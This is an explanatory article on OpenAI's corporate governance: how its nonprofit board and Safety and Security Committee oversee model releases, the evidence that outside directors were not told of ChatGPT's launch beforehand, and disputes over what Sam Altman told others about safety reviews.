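# OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and the release of models

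## OpenAI's boards and what it means to oversee a release

OpenAI is an American developer of artificial intelligence (AI), best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in November 2022. A nonprofit corporation controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, so the nonprofit's directors are the highest authority in the organisation. The information those directors receive about a new model before its release, and their power to act on it, have changed several times since ChatGPT launched. Since May 2024, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has been the main body overseeing model releases.

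### The nonprofit and the company it controls

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the mission includes the safe development and distribution of the technology.

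In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to fund research on a larger scale. In a 2020 state filing, OpenAI described the subsidiary as a Delaware limited partnership, OpenAI L.P., to which the nonprofit had contributed assets. The subsidiary's legal form later changed, but the nonprofit remained in control. OpenAI (2025) announced a restructuring plan in May 2025 and described the business as a limited liability company that had been under the nonprofit since 2019.

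OpenAI's outside investors bought a share of the business without a vote on how to run it. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure and reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. Investors could still apply informal pressure by withholding future money, and Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on, according to a second Fortune (2023) article.

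The present structure dates from 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) and the business became OpenAI Group PBC (the Group), a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the Group's shares, worth about $130 billion, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff, former staff and other investors. Although it holds a minority of the shares, the Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights, under which it alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from the Not For Private Gain campaign says that the Foundation's right to remove those directors is not exclusive. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and obtained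 conditions on safety.

### Who has sat on the controlling board

An outside director, in what follows, is a director who is neither an executive nor an employee of OpenAI. The nonprofit's board had these members at three points:

- November 2022 (nine directors): chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; and, as outside directors, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, former congressman Will Hurd, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink.
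- After November 2023 (three directors): Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo.
- October 2026 (eleven directors): Altman; and, as outside directors, Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, retired general Paul Nakasone, infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, Nubank founder David Vélez, BNY chief executive Robin Vince, and AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

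The directors' names for 2022 come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database of the nonprofit's tax filings. They match the count in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, which reports nine voting directors at year end, six of them independent. The year-end list is very probably correct for November too, since Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* shows no changes to the board during 2022.

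Three outside directors then left within about seven months. Loeber dates Hoffman's departure to January 2023, Zilis's to March and Hurd's to July. OpenAI had not filled their seats by 17 November, when the board dismissed Altman. Newsday counted six directors before the dismissal and four after it. Altman returned as chief executive within days, under the new board of three listed in Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI’s new board members?*. D'Angelo is the only outside director on all three lists.

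The board began growing again in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Instacart chief executive Fidji Simo were joining and that Altman was returning. Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi joined later, and Summers and Simo have since left. The two bankers joined in July 2026. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) connected their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined in September.

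Most of these people also sit on the Group's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano joined both boards, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's own notice, he is a non-voting observer at the Group. Kolter has the same status there. The other nine Foundation directors vote on both boards. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. It also means that when the Foundation supervises the Group's directors, nine of its eleven members are supervising themselves.

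### Directors, managers and the duty of oversight

In any corporation of this size, directors supervise the managers who run it. At OpenAI, the chief executive and his staff decide what to train, how to test it, when to release it and what to charge. The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss him. They also vote on a small number of very large decisions, such as the terms of the 2025 restructuring, which the nonprofit's board approved unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers.

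Directors still have a legal duty of oversight between those rare votes. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the state's Supreme Court gave a good modern statement of that duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no food safety committee and no routine that required managers to report to it on the subject. The court allowed the suit to go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of board-level monitoring and reporting, and it put particular weight on risks central to the business. Directors must also pay attention to the information the system produces.

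This is a modest standard. A claimant has to show bad faith, and directors who tried honestly and failed will usually have met the duty. The court did not suggest that Blue Bell's directors should have approved each flavour before it went on sale. By analogy, the decision would seem to require an AI developer's directors to receive regular reports on model safety and read them, but not to vote on each model.

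Enforcement also differs at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to sue its directors, as happened at Blue Bell. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

### Five levels of involvement in a launch

"Oversight" of an upcoming product launch can mean very different things. The five arrangements below run from weakest to strongest.

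1. Told afterwards. Managers launch the model and report on it later, for instance in the papers for the next board meeting. Directors need only a short account of what happened, and no time at all before the launch. They can press for changes to the product or to the next launch, but the decision itself has passed them by.

2. Told beforehand. Directors learn of the launch while it is still a plan, though managers need not wait for an answer. They need the date, a description of the model and its known risks, and enough notice to read these and raise an alarm. Kolter's position at the Group is an example of a right to information: he may attend every meeting of its board, and he receives what its directors regularly receive, together with any further safety information they get. The limit of such a right is easy to see. If managers tell the Group's directors nothing before a launch, Kolter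 is entitled to nothing before it either.

3. Consulted. Managers ask for the directors' view before deciding, and remain free to reject it. This takes more than a notice, because a useful opinion depends on the test results, the planned safeguards and the alternatives to launching. The timing matters as much as the content, since advice that arrives after managers have promised customers a date will rarely move it. The Safety and Security Committee started out in an advisory position of this kind, although it was advising fellow directors: OpenAI (2024) gave it the job of making recommendations to the full board, which kept the decision.

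4. Able to stop it. The launch goes ahead unless directors intervene. The committee's present power is an example. Under the conditions that Delaware obtained in 2025, it can require the company to halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. To use a power like this, directors must know that a launch is coming, and they must understand the evidence well enough to contradict the people who produced it. They must also be able to meet before the launch date.

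5. Required to approve it. Nothing goes out until the directors have voted in favour. OpenAI's board acted in this way on the 2025 restructuring, which was of course a transaction and not a product. For a model, directors would need the full case for its safety, probably some advice from people outside the project, and a place in the schedule for every launch that falls under the rule.

The last two levels are close in law but far apart in practice. When directors do nothing, a model is released if they only have the power to stop it, but held back if it needs their approval. Descriptions of OpenAI's arrangements often fail to distinguish the two. Not For Private Gain, for example, refers to the Foundation's "approval rights" over safety and security decisions and counts the power to halt a release among them. It can be hard to tell from outside the company which arrangement applies, because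 when a model launches on schedule, the directors may have actively approved it, raised no objection, or not known about it.

A strong formal power also gives directors very little if they lack the weaker levels of oversight. Directors who can halt a launch but learn of it from the newspapers are at the first level for that launch.

Time and staff limit what directors can do at any of these levels. In its tax return for 2022, OpenAI's nonprofit reported that each of the six outside directors spent an average of three hours a week on all of its business (McCauley spent a further three on related organisations). The figure looks like an estimate because it is the same round number for all six, so it should be treated with caution. Three hours a week is about 150 hours a year, which is enough to read regular reports and question the chief executive, but little time to judge the technical evidence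 on each new model. The nonprofit reported only two employees in the same return. The directors therefore had almost no staff of their own to check what the company told them, and depended on the managers they were supervising.

OpenAI has increased pay for its outside directors. In 2022, four of the six received no pay and the other two received $75,000 each. By 2024, several were receiving around $140,000 from organisations related to the nonprofit, according to figures ProPublica extracted from the tax filings. The higher pay suggests that OpenAI expects more of their time, but it does not show how they spend it.

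### How closely a nonprofit board should be involved

The usual view in business is that directors do not approve products. Part-time directors know less about a product than the people who made it, and a software company launches too many things for a board that meets every month or two. Approving launches also weakens accountability, because if one goes wrong, the directors have to judge their own decision, and the chief executive can fairly reply that they agreed to it. On this view, the board should choose the chief executive, set the rules managers must follow, and make sure the reporting system is good enough to reveal when managers break them.

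A nonprofit with a public mission has reasons to want more oversight from its board than an ordinary company does. In an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, and harm to outsiders concerns the shareholders mainly when it leads to lost sales, fines or lawsuits. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to care about the harm itself, even if it never costs the company anything. Unlike shareholders, the people they serve have no shares to sell and cannot vote the board out.

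OpenAI also treats releasing a model as part of its mission. In the section on charitable accomplishments, its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists the deployment of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, among the milestones that the nonprofit reached through its control of the business. Since OpenAI counts a product launch as a charitable achievement, it can hardly treat the decision to launch as a purely commercial matter for managers.

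These reasons are strongest for the few releases that bring a new and serious risk. For those, they support giving directors at least the power to stop a launch, and early enough notice to use it. They do not by themselves justify a vote on every product, and few people would want eleven directors to debate a new voice for ChatGPT. They also leave the practical objections about time and knowledge unanswered. If managers decide which releases are risky enough for the board, directors can stop only the ones managers consider serious, unless the rules for sorting releases are clear enough for directors to check.

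## What directors knew in advance of the ChatGPT launch

Advance notice means that directors are told about a launch while it is still being planned. Even this basic step can fail if only some directors are told, if the notice arrives the night before, or if it describes the product so vaguely that directors see nothing to ask about.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three of its six outside directors at the time have since said that managers did not tell the board beforehand.

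### Toner's claim and its parts

The best-known account comes from Helen Toner, who told The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024 that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information. Her first example was ChatGPT: "the board was not informed in advance. We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." The quotation follows the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Most of her other examples concerned the accuracy of what Altman told directors, including what he said about safety reviews. She gave all these examples as background to his dismissal in November 2023.

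Some press reports presented this as a statement about the entire board. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, summarised Toner as saying that the launch was "withheld from the board". That cannot be literally true, because three of the nine directors were running the company. Altman announced the launch himself, in a thread reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. It is hard to believe that the other two, Brockman and Sutskever, did not know beforehand. Toner must have meant the outside directors, or the board as a body, which would have learned of the launch through an email to all its members or a meeting agenda.

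Even though the executives knew about the launch, the outside directors needed to be told too. Their job is to question managers' plans, and they can't question a plan they don't know about.

The technology behind ChatGPT, however, was not secret. OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, a language model that software developers had been able to use in their own products since the spring of 2022. Toner said in a deposition that OpenAI demonstrated the model's successor, GPT-4, to the board that summer, according to extracts published by Heath (2026) in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. The launch on 30 November added a version trained for conversation and a free website where the public could use it. The outside directors therefore knew that OpenAI had models of this kind, and stronger ones, but lacked notice of the product, its launch date and its audience.

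Toner's second sentence, about learning of ChatGPT on Twitter, has less support than her first. She said "we", but the other directors' accounts describe the lack of notice and do not explain how each of them found out. How they found out also matters less, because a director who first heard of ChatGPT from a newspaper or a friend would have had no more warning.

### The replies from Altman and the later board

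Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time of the interview, said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the earlier board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security, or the pace of development. Taylor's statement did not address whether anybody had told the outside directors about ChatGPT. OpenAI itself did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024).

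Altman replied two days later, on 30 May, when an interviewer asked him about Toner's criticisms in general during a video appearance at a United Nations conference in Geneva. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* quotes him as saying "I disagree with her recollection of events" and not wanting to get into a "line-by-line refutation". Toner had made several allegations, and Altman's answer could apply to any or all of them. He does not appear to have claimed publicly, then or since, that he told the outside directors about ChatGPT before it launched.

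Taylor and Larry Summers, who both joined the board after the dismissal, gave the fullest reply the same day in an article for The Economist. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes the relevant passage. They wrote that ChatGPT was released "as a research project" to learn how useful OpenAI's models were in conversation, and that GPT-3.5 had by then "been available for more than eight months". They also said that in their six months on the board they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

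That last remark covers a period that began a year after the launch, so it is of little use as evidence about 2022. Neither Taylor nor Summers was a director then, so neither could speak from memory about what the board had known. But they had the results of the WilmerHale review, for which the firm went through 30,000 documents and interviewed members of the earlier board. If the firm had found a message telling the outside directors of the launch, this article was an obvious place to mention it. Its absence is only modest evidence that there was no such message, since the review was about the dismissal and the lawyers may never have looked for one. Taylor and Summers also did not dispute that directors lacked notice, arguing instead that the launch had been too small to matter.

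### Sworn evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had a duty to use the charity's assets only for that mission, and evidence that they had withheld information from the charity's directors would have helped his case.

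Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026, when a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its advisory verdict, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's directors had advance notice of ChatGPT, or on whether the witnesses who discussed it were reliable. However, three of the six people who were outside directors in November 2022 did testify under oath in the case.

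Toner testified in a video deposition, recorded under oath before the trial, which Musk's lawyers played to the jury on 6 May. She said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to the live notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". The lack of notice led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

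Local News Matters (2026) quotes Toner's sentence without the word "very", and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) replaces the word with an ellipsis. With "very", the complaint is that directors received too little information, which is milder than saying they received none. Local News Matters also gives the subject of her complaint as "ChatGPT-4", which looks like a mistake, since the other reports refer to ChatGPT and the board had seen GPT-4 months earlier.

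In extracts that Heath published from Tasha McCauley's 2025 deposition, a lawyer takes her through a list of incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal. When the lawyer names his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", she answers "Yes". Her answer amounts to agreement under oath that the failure happened and that she thought it serious, but the lawyer supplied the wording and she adds no detail about who knew what.

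Shivon Zilis, who testified in person, went further than Toner had. She said that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally, she said. AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which reposts an update from The Verge, adds that the matter came up at a board meeting. Zilis left in March 2023, so the meeting must have been within about four months of the launch, well before Altman's dismissal and before anyone had sued. If the minutes record the complaint, they would be better evidence than any witness's memory three years later.

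According to the same update, Zilis said that nobody discussed the "broad release" of ChatGPT with the board. If the phrase is hers, directors could still have heard of a chatbot in development, or of a limited test, without learning that OpenAI was about to open it to everyone.

Zilis is not a neutral witness. She has four children with Musk and has worked for three of his companies, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. OpenAI's side portrayed her as an ally who kept doing Musk's bidding from inside the company, according to California Insider (2026), and its lawyer Sarah Eddy repeatedly confronted her with differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition. The phrase "entire board" is also an exaggeration if it includes Altman. Yet Local News Matters lists the main points of Eddy's cross-examination as Musk's plans for Tesla, OpenAI's early promises and Zilis's vote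 for a Microsoft contract, and does not include the ChatGPT launch.

Toner and McCauley have reasons to think badly of Altman, whom they voted to dismiss, but neither has Zilis's ties to Musk. Toner's testimony repeats what she said on the podcast, so it doesn't independently support her account. McCauley's and Zilis's agreement is stronger evidence. D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd do not appear to have given public accounts, and one of them may have heard about the launch informally. Still, three directors have said or accepted under oath that the board had no notice, and the company has responded with a general disagreement and an argument about importance. Toner's main claim is therefore very probably true of the outside directors as a group.

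Her conclusion about Altman's motives is less secure. On 1 October 2022, two months before the launch, he emailed the board that OpenAI wanted to build a different model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own hardware, and to release it soon, before a competitor did. He promised more discussion at the next board meeting. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through the lawsuit. Altman evidently told directors about some releases in advance, so his silence about ChatGPT need not have been part of a policy of secrecy. He may have thought it too minor to mention.

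### Whether the launch was important enough to report

There is good evidence that people at OpenAI thought the launch was minor. According to an account in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Staff who knew about the launch ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but according to Brockman, ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers.

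Taylor and Summers' argument therefore has some merit. Managers cannot warn directors about an effect they do not expect, and directors would soon stop reading memos if they received one for every small experiment. If Altman had written to the outside directors in mid-November, he might have told them that OpenAI was putting a chat version of an existing model online to see how people used it, and that perhaps tens of thousands would try it. Probably none of them would have asked him to wait.

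Even so, calling the release "research" weakens the argument. If OpenAI released ChatGPT to learn how useful its models were in conversation, it did not yet know how people would use it or how many would, which is a reason to tell the board. The age of the underlying model is not very reassuring either, because the same model can do different harm when different people use it. A developer who builds on a model has to write software and usually has a purpose in mind, whereas anyone, including a schoolchild or a fraudster, can start using a free website within a minute. A board concerned with safety would want to hear about changes in who can use a model as well as in what it can do.

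The launch was also relevant to a decision the directors would soon have to make. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, OpenAI had been negotiating a further $10 billion investment from Microsoft since the summer of 2022, and Microsoft had told Altman that the money depended on $100 million in revenue. The filing presents one side of a lawsuit, but the contract itself is not in doubt, and Zilis was among the directors who voted for it in 2023. Directors weighing such a deal had an interest in knowing about a new product for the general public, even an experimental one.

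Altman's October email makes it harder to argue that telling the board about ChatGPT would have taken too much time. In a few sentences, he told the board about a planned model roughly as capable as GPT-3, an older and weaker system than the one behind ChatGPT. There was a reason to treat that plan differently, since the company could not take back a model once people had downloaded it, but could switch off a website. Still, a message of similar length about ChatGPT would have taken only minutes to write.

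The outside directors should have heard about ChatGPT before its launch, because they were there to oversee decisions such as opening a model to the public. Its later success adds little to the case, since the same notice would have been due if only 5,000 people had ever tried it. The omission seems less serious than phrases such as "withheld from the board" imply, because nothing in the evidence suggests that managers hid a launch they knew to be momentous. The more serious fault was that the board relied on Altman to judge what was worth mentioning. In the terms of the *Marchand* decision, it lacked a routine that would bring such things to it whether or not he found them interesting.

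### What a written notice rule would have needed

A rule requiring managers to report "significant" or "major" launches would have made no difference in November 2022, because the managers applying it did not think ChatGPT was a major launch. To cover ChatGPT, a rule had to be based on facts known before the launch. The table compares some possible triggers.

| Managers must notify directors of... | Would it have caught ChatGPT? | Main difficulty |
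|---|---|---|
| Any product they consider major | No. They saw a low-key preview | Managers judge their own launch |
| Any new underlying model | Doubtful. GPT-3.5 was already available | Somebody must define "new" |
| Any launch expected to draw a million users in its first month | Probably not. The highest guess was 100,000 in the first week | Depends on a forecast |
| Any model that people can download and keep | No. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own computers | Misses everything offered online |
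| Any model opened to the general public in a new form | Yes | Brings in many minor products |

Only the last of these triggers clearly works, because it doesn't depend on how much managers expect to happen. A clause would have to state that it applies even to releases labeled with words such as "preview", "beta" or "research", since exempting them would leave the rule with little effect. It would also need to cover a change of audience, such as opening a product to anyone who signs up after a few hundred people have tested it.

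The rule would then have to name the recipients. "The board" is too vague when some directors are executives, since Altman could accurately say that members of the board knew about ChatGPT. A named officer, such as the company secretary, should notify every outside director in writing. A dated email from November 2022 would also have settled the 2024 disagreement between Toner and Altman about her recollection.

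The length of notice is harder to set. A month would suit directors but would be unrealistic for a company that sometimes decides on a launch and carries it out within weeks. A week might be enough for an ordinary product if directors could ask for a call before the launch date. For urgent releases, the rule could allow less notice but require managers to state the reason in the notice, so that directors could see how often managers claimed urgency.

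A page would be enough to tell directors who could use the product, what it added to anything already public, what testing had found, and how OpenAI could limit or withdraw it. For ChatGPT, the comparison with existing products would have been the useful part, because managers would have had to explain that GPT-3.5 was old but access for the general public was new. The two sides later argued over this point without addressing each other's arguments.

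A broad trigger would give directors more notices to read. If it produced two a month and each took a director a quarter of an hour, that would be six hours a year, out of the roughly 150 that OpenAI's outside directors reported for 2022. This seems tolerable, though it would grow with the number of products. A company that launched something every few days would do better to send a regular calendar of releases with the unusual ones marked.

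Even a well-drafted notice would have wrongly forecast a modest audience, because that is what OpenAI's staff expected. A rule can allow for such errors by requiring a second report when events differ sharply from the first, for instance when use exceeds the forecast tenfold or when people use the product for a purpose that nobody had tested. Use of ChatGPT passed ten times the highest guess in its first five days. Under such a rule, the outside directors would have received a second report in early December 2022, when OpenAI could still have capped the number of users or narrowed what the chatbot would answer.

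## What directors were told about safety reviews

Directors can know that a launch is coming and still be wrong about the safety checks done before it. Suppose a chief executive tells the board on Monday that a model will be released on Friday and has passed its safety review, when the reviewers have not yet met. This may be worse than telling directors nothing about safety, because they might then ask, but they probably won't if they think the review is finished.

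Directors have accurate information about a safety review if they are told correctly whether it took place, who carried it out, what it covered, and what the reviewers decided, including any conditions they set. A chief executive who gives a false account may be lying, or he may have misremembered, trusted a colleague who was mistaken, or used the word "approved" loosely. Directors are equally badly placed to oversee the launch in every case, but the reason matters when they decide whether to keep him.

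### Toner's charge about safety processes

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner said that Altman had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety procedures OpenAI had, according to the transcript in Transformer. She said this made it "basically impossible" for directors to judge whether the procedures worked or needed changing.

Toner's charge is more serious than the complaint about ChatGPT but vaguer, since she named no process, model or date. Press accounts and court testimony describe three episodes that seem to be the kind she meant. All three concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft.

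### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board's job was to review new models for major risks before their public release, according to a June 2024 New York Times report republished by NZ Herald. It was part of OpenAI and Microsoft's preparations for a launch, whereas OpenAI's board of directors supervised the company as a whole. A joint body made sense because a model could reach the public through either company, in ChatGPT or in a Microsoft product such as the Bing search engine.

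The New York Times did not name the body's members, and neither company seems to have published a list. The members were presumably staff from both companies. If Altman was one of them, he would have known the body's decisions first-hand and had less excuse for misreporting them.

The outside directors needed somebody to tell them about those decisions, usually Altman, whom Toner described in the same interview as the board's "main conduit to the company".

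Some staff doubted that the reviews had much effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024, told the New York Times that the company's safety procedures, including the Deployment Safety Board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean the reviewers approved everything with little scrutiny, or that most launches were ready by the time they reached review.

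### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the Deployment Safety Board's approval. He said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

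Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Warren, a Democratic senator, and Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft had at first denied the test and later withdrew its denial. Their footnotes cite the New York Times, so the letter is probably not an independent source. Still, a company rarely withdraws a denial like this without cause, so the test probably did use GPT-4. Kokotajlo's account of how the reviewers responded remains second-hand.

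Altman reportedly did not tell OpenAI's directors about this. The claim comes from *The Optimist*, a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. The newspaper published an excerpt in March 2025, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it.

Microsoft ran the test, so it was primarily responsible for failing to seek approval. How far Altman was at fault depends on when he found out. If he knew while the directors were still relying on the Deployment Safety Board, he had good reason to tell them, because the test showed that a partner could give the public an unreleased model without going through the review. His silence was an omission, not a false statement, but it would have left directors mistaken about how well the review worked.

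### The three GPT-4 features

The second episode fits Toner's charge most closely because it concerns what Altman told the directors about a review's result. According to the same summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This was presumably around December, since the board had first seen GPT-4 demonstrated that summer.

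If this is right, the directors believed that two features had passed a safety review when they had not. An error about two of the three features is harder to attribute to carelessness than an error about one, particularly when the features were controversial enough for the board to discuss.

Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and Toner is the most obvious source for what she later learned. Neither Altman's exact words nor the reviewers' decisions are public. He might have been reporting an approval in principle, an approval that depended on further work, or the view of OpenAI's reviewers before Microsoft's had agreed. Any of these would still have misled directors who took "approved" to mean that the review was over. Altman does not appear to have answered this claim in public.

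### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute over it differs from the other two because the disputed statement went to a fellow manager, not to the directors.

According to the podcast Jawbreaker, Hagey reported that Altman told colleagues that OpenAI's legal team saw no need for the Deployment Safety Board to review the model, and that the company's top lawyer denied having taken this view. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was one of those colleagues. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that, in recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth about the legal team. She also testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI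 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

The outside directors learned of the dispute from a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and himself a director. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Mira Murati, the lawyer Jason Kwon and the Deployment Safety Board. Lawyers questioned Sutskever about this section in October 2025, and his answers, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, weakened it considerably. All its screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

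Sutskever did not retract the memo. He said he had learned no new facts that changed his view, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony partly supplies that knowledge, because she heard Altman's statement herself. Whether the statement was false depends on an earlier conversation between Altman and Kwon, which only they know firsthand. Kwon's reported denial supports Murati. A misunderstanding is still possible, for instance if Kwon said that no contract required a review and Altman took him to mean that OpenAI could do without one.

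Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the 2026 trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked Schizer, a governance expert, to assume this was true, and Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Local News Matters. The answer is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the assumption was correct. Murati's "no" was about what Altman had told her, and does not establish that the model skipped the review.

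The episode therefore adds little support to the claim that Altman misinformed directors, who may have heard nothing about the matter until the memo arrived. It is better evidence of a weakness below the board, because if the chief executive and the chief technology officer could disagree about whether a model needed a review, the board could not safely assume that every model had received one.

### How the directors came to distrust Altman

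By the time GPT-4 Turbo came out, the outside directors were already considering dismissing Altman, and a separate discovery had increased their doubts. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which also draws on Hagey's excerpt, reports that a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies, seemed not to be paying out to its intended investors. Months later the board found out that Altman owned the fund. This had nothing to do with model safety, but Toner said Altman had constantly told the board he had no financial interest in OpenAI.

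Sutskever then telephoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati. Toner said that in October two executives told directors they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots as evidence. Adam D'Angelo, or perhaps all three remaining outside directors, asked Sutskever to collect evidence too. He sent his memo to D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought that Altman, on learning of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

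The three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, according to Silicon UK, but gave no examples. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

The directors had lost faith in Altman for telling them things that weren't true, but they checked some of their own information poorly. They relied on Sutskever's memo, parts of which he had not verified. In it he suggested people for the board to speak to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he testified that he did not know whether anyone had done so. Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they feared Altman would find out and undermine them, so they could not ask him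 or most of his colleagues for another account of the events. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

Secrecy also made the decision hard to explain afterwards. The directors failed to persuade executives and employees, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, later said that more than 95% of the staff had asked for Altman's return. Altman was back within days. Sutskever signed the letter supporting him, and has testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

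### What the WilmerHale review settled

The new board set up a special committee to look into the dismissal. Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, which finished its review in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that the report itself was not available to "employees, the press or the public".

In his reply to Toner's podcast interview, Taylor said the review had ruled out safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as reasons for Altman's dismissal. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman.

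This finding is about the directors' motives, though people have read it as a finding that nothing was wrong with safety at OpenAI. A board may dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes what he tells it, even if it does not think any particular product is dangerous, and Toner's account of what happened is close to this. Taylor's list also covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but it does not mention statements to the directors, which were the subject of Toner's complaint. The review's published conclusion is therefore compatible with her complaint and does not address it.

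The lawyers may have examined the three episodes and found innocent explanations. They interviewed Sutskever. In his deposition, he said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale compared what Altman told the board with what the Deployment Safety Board had decided.

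### A pattern of deception or a confused process

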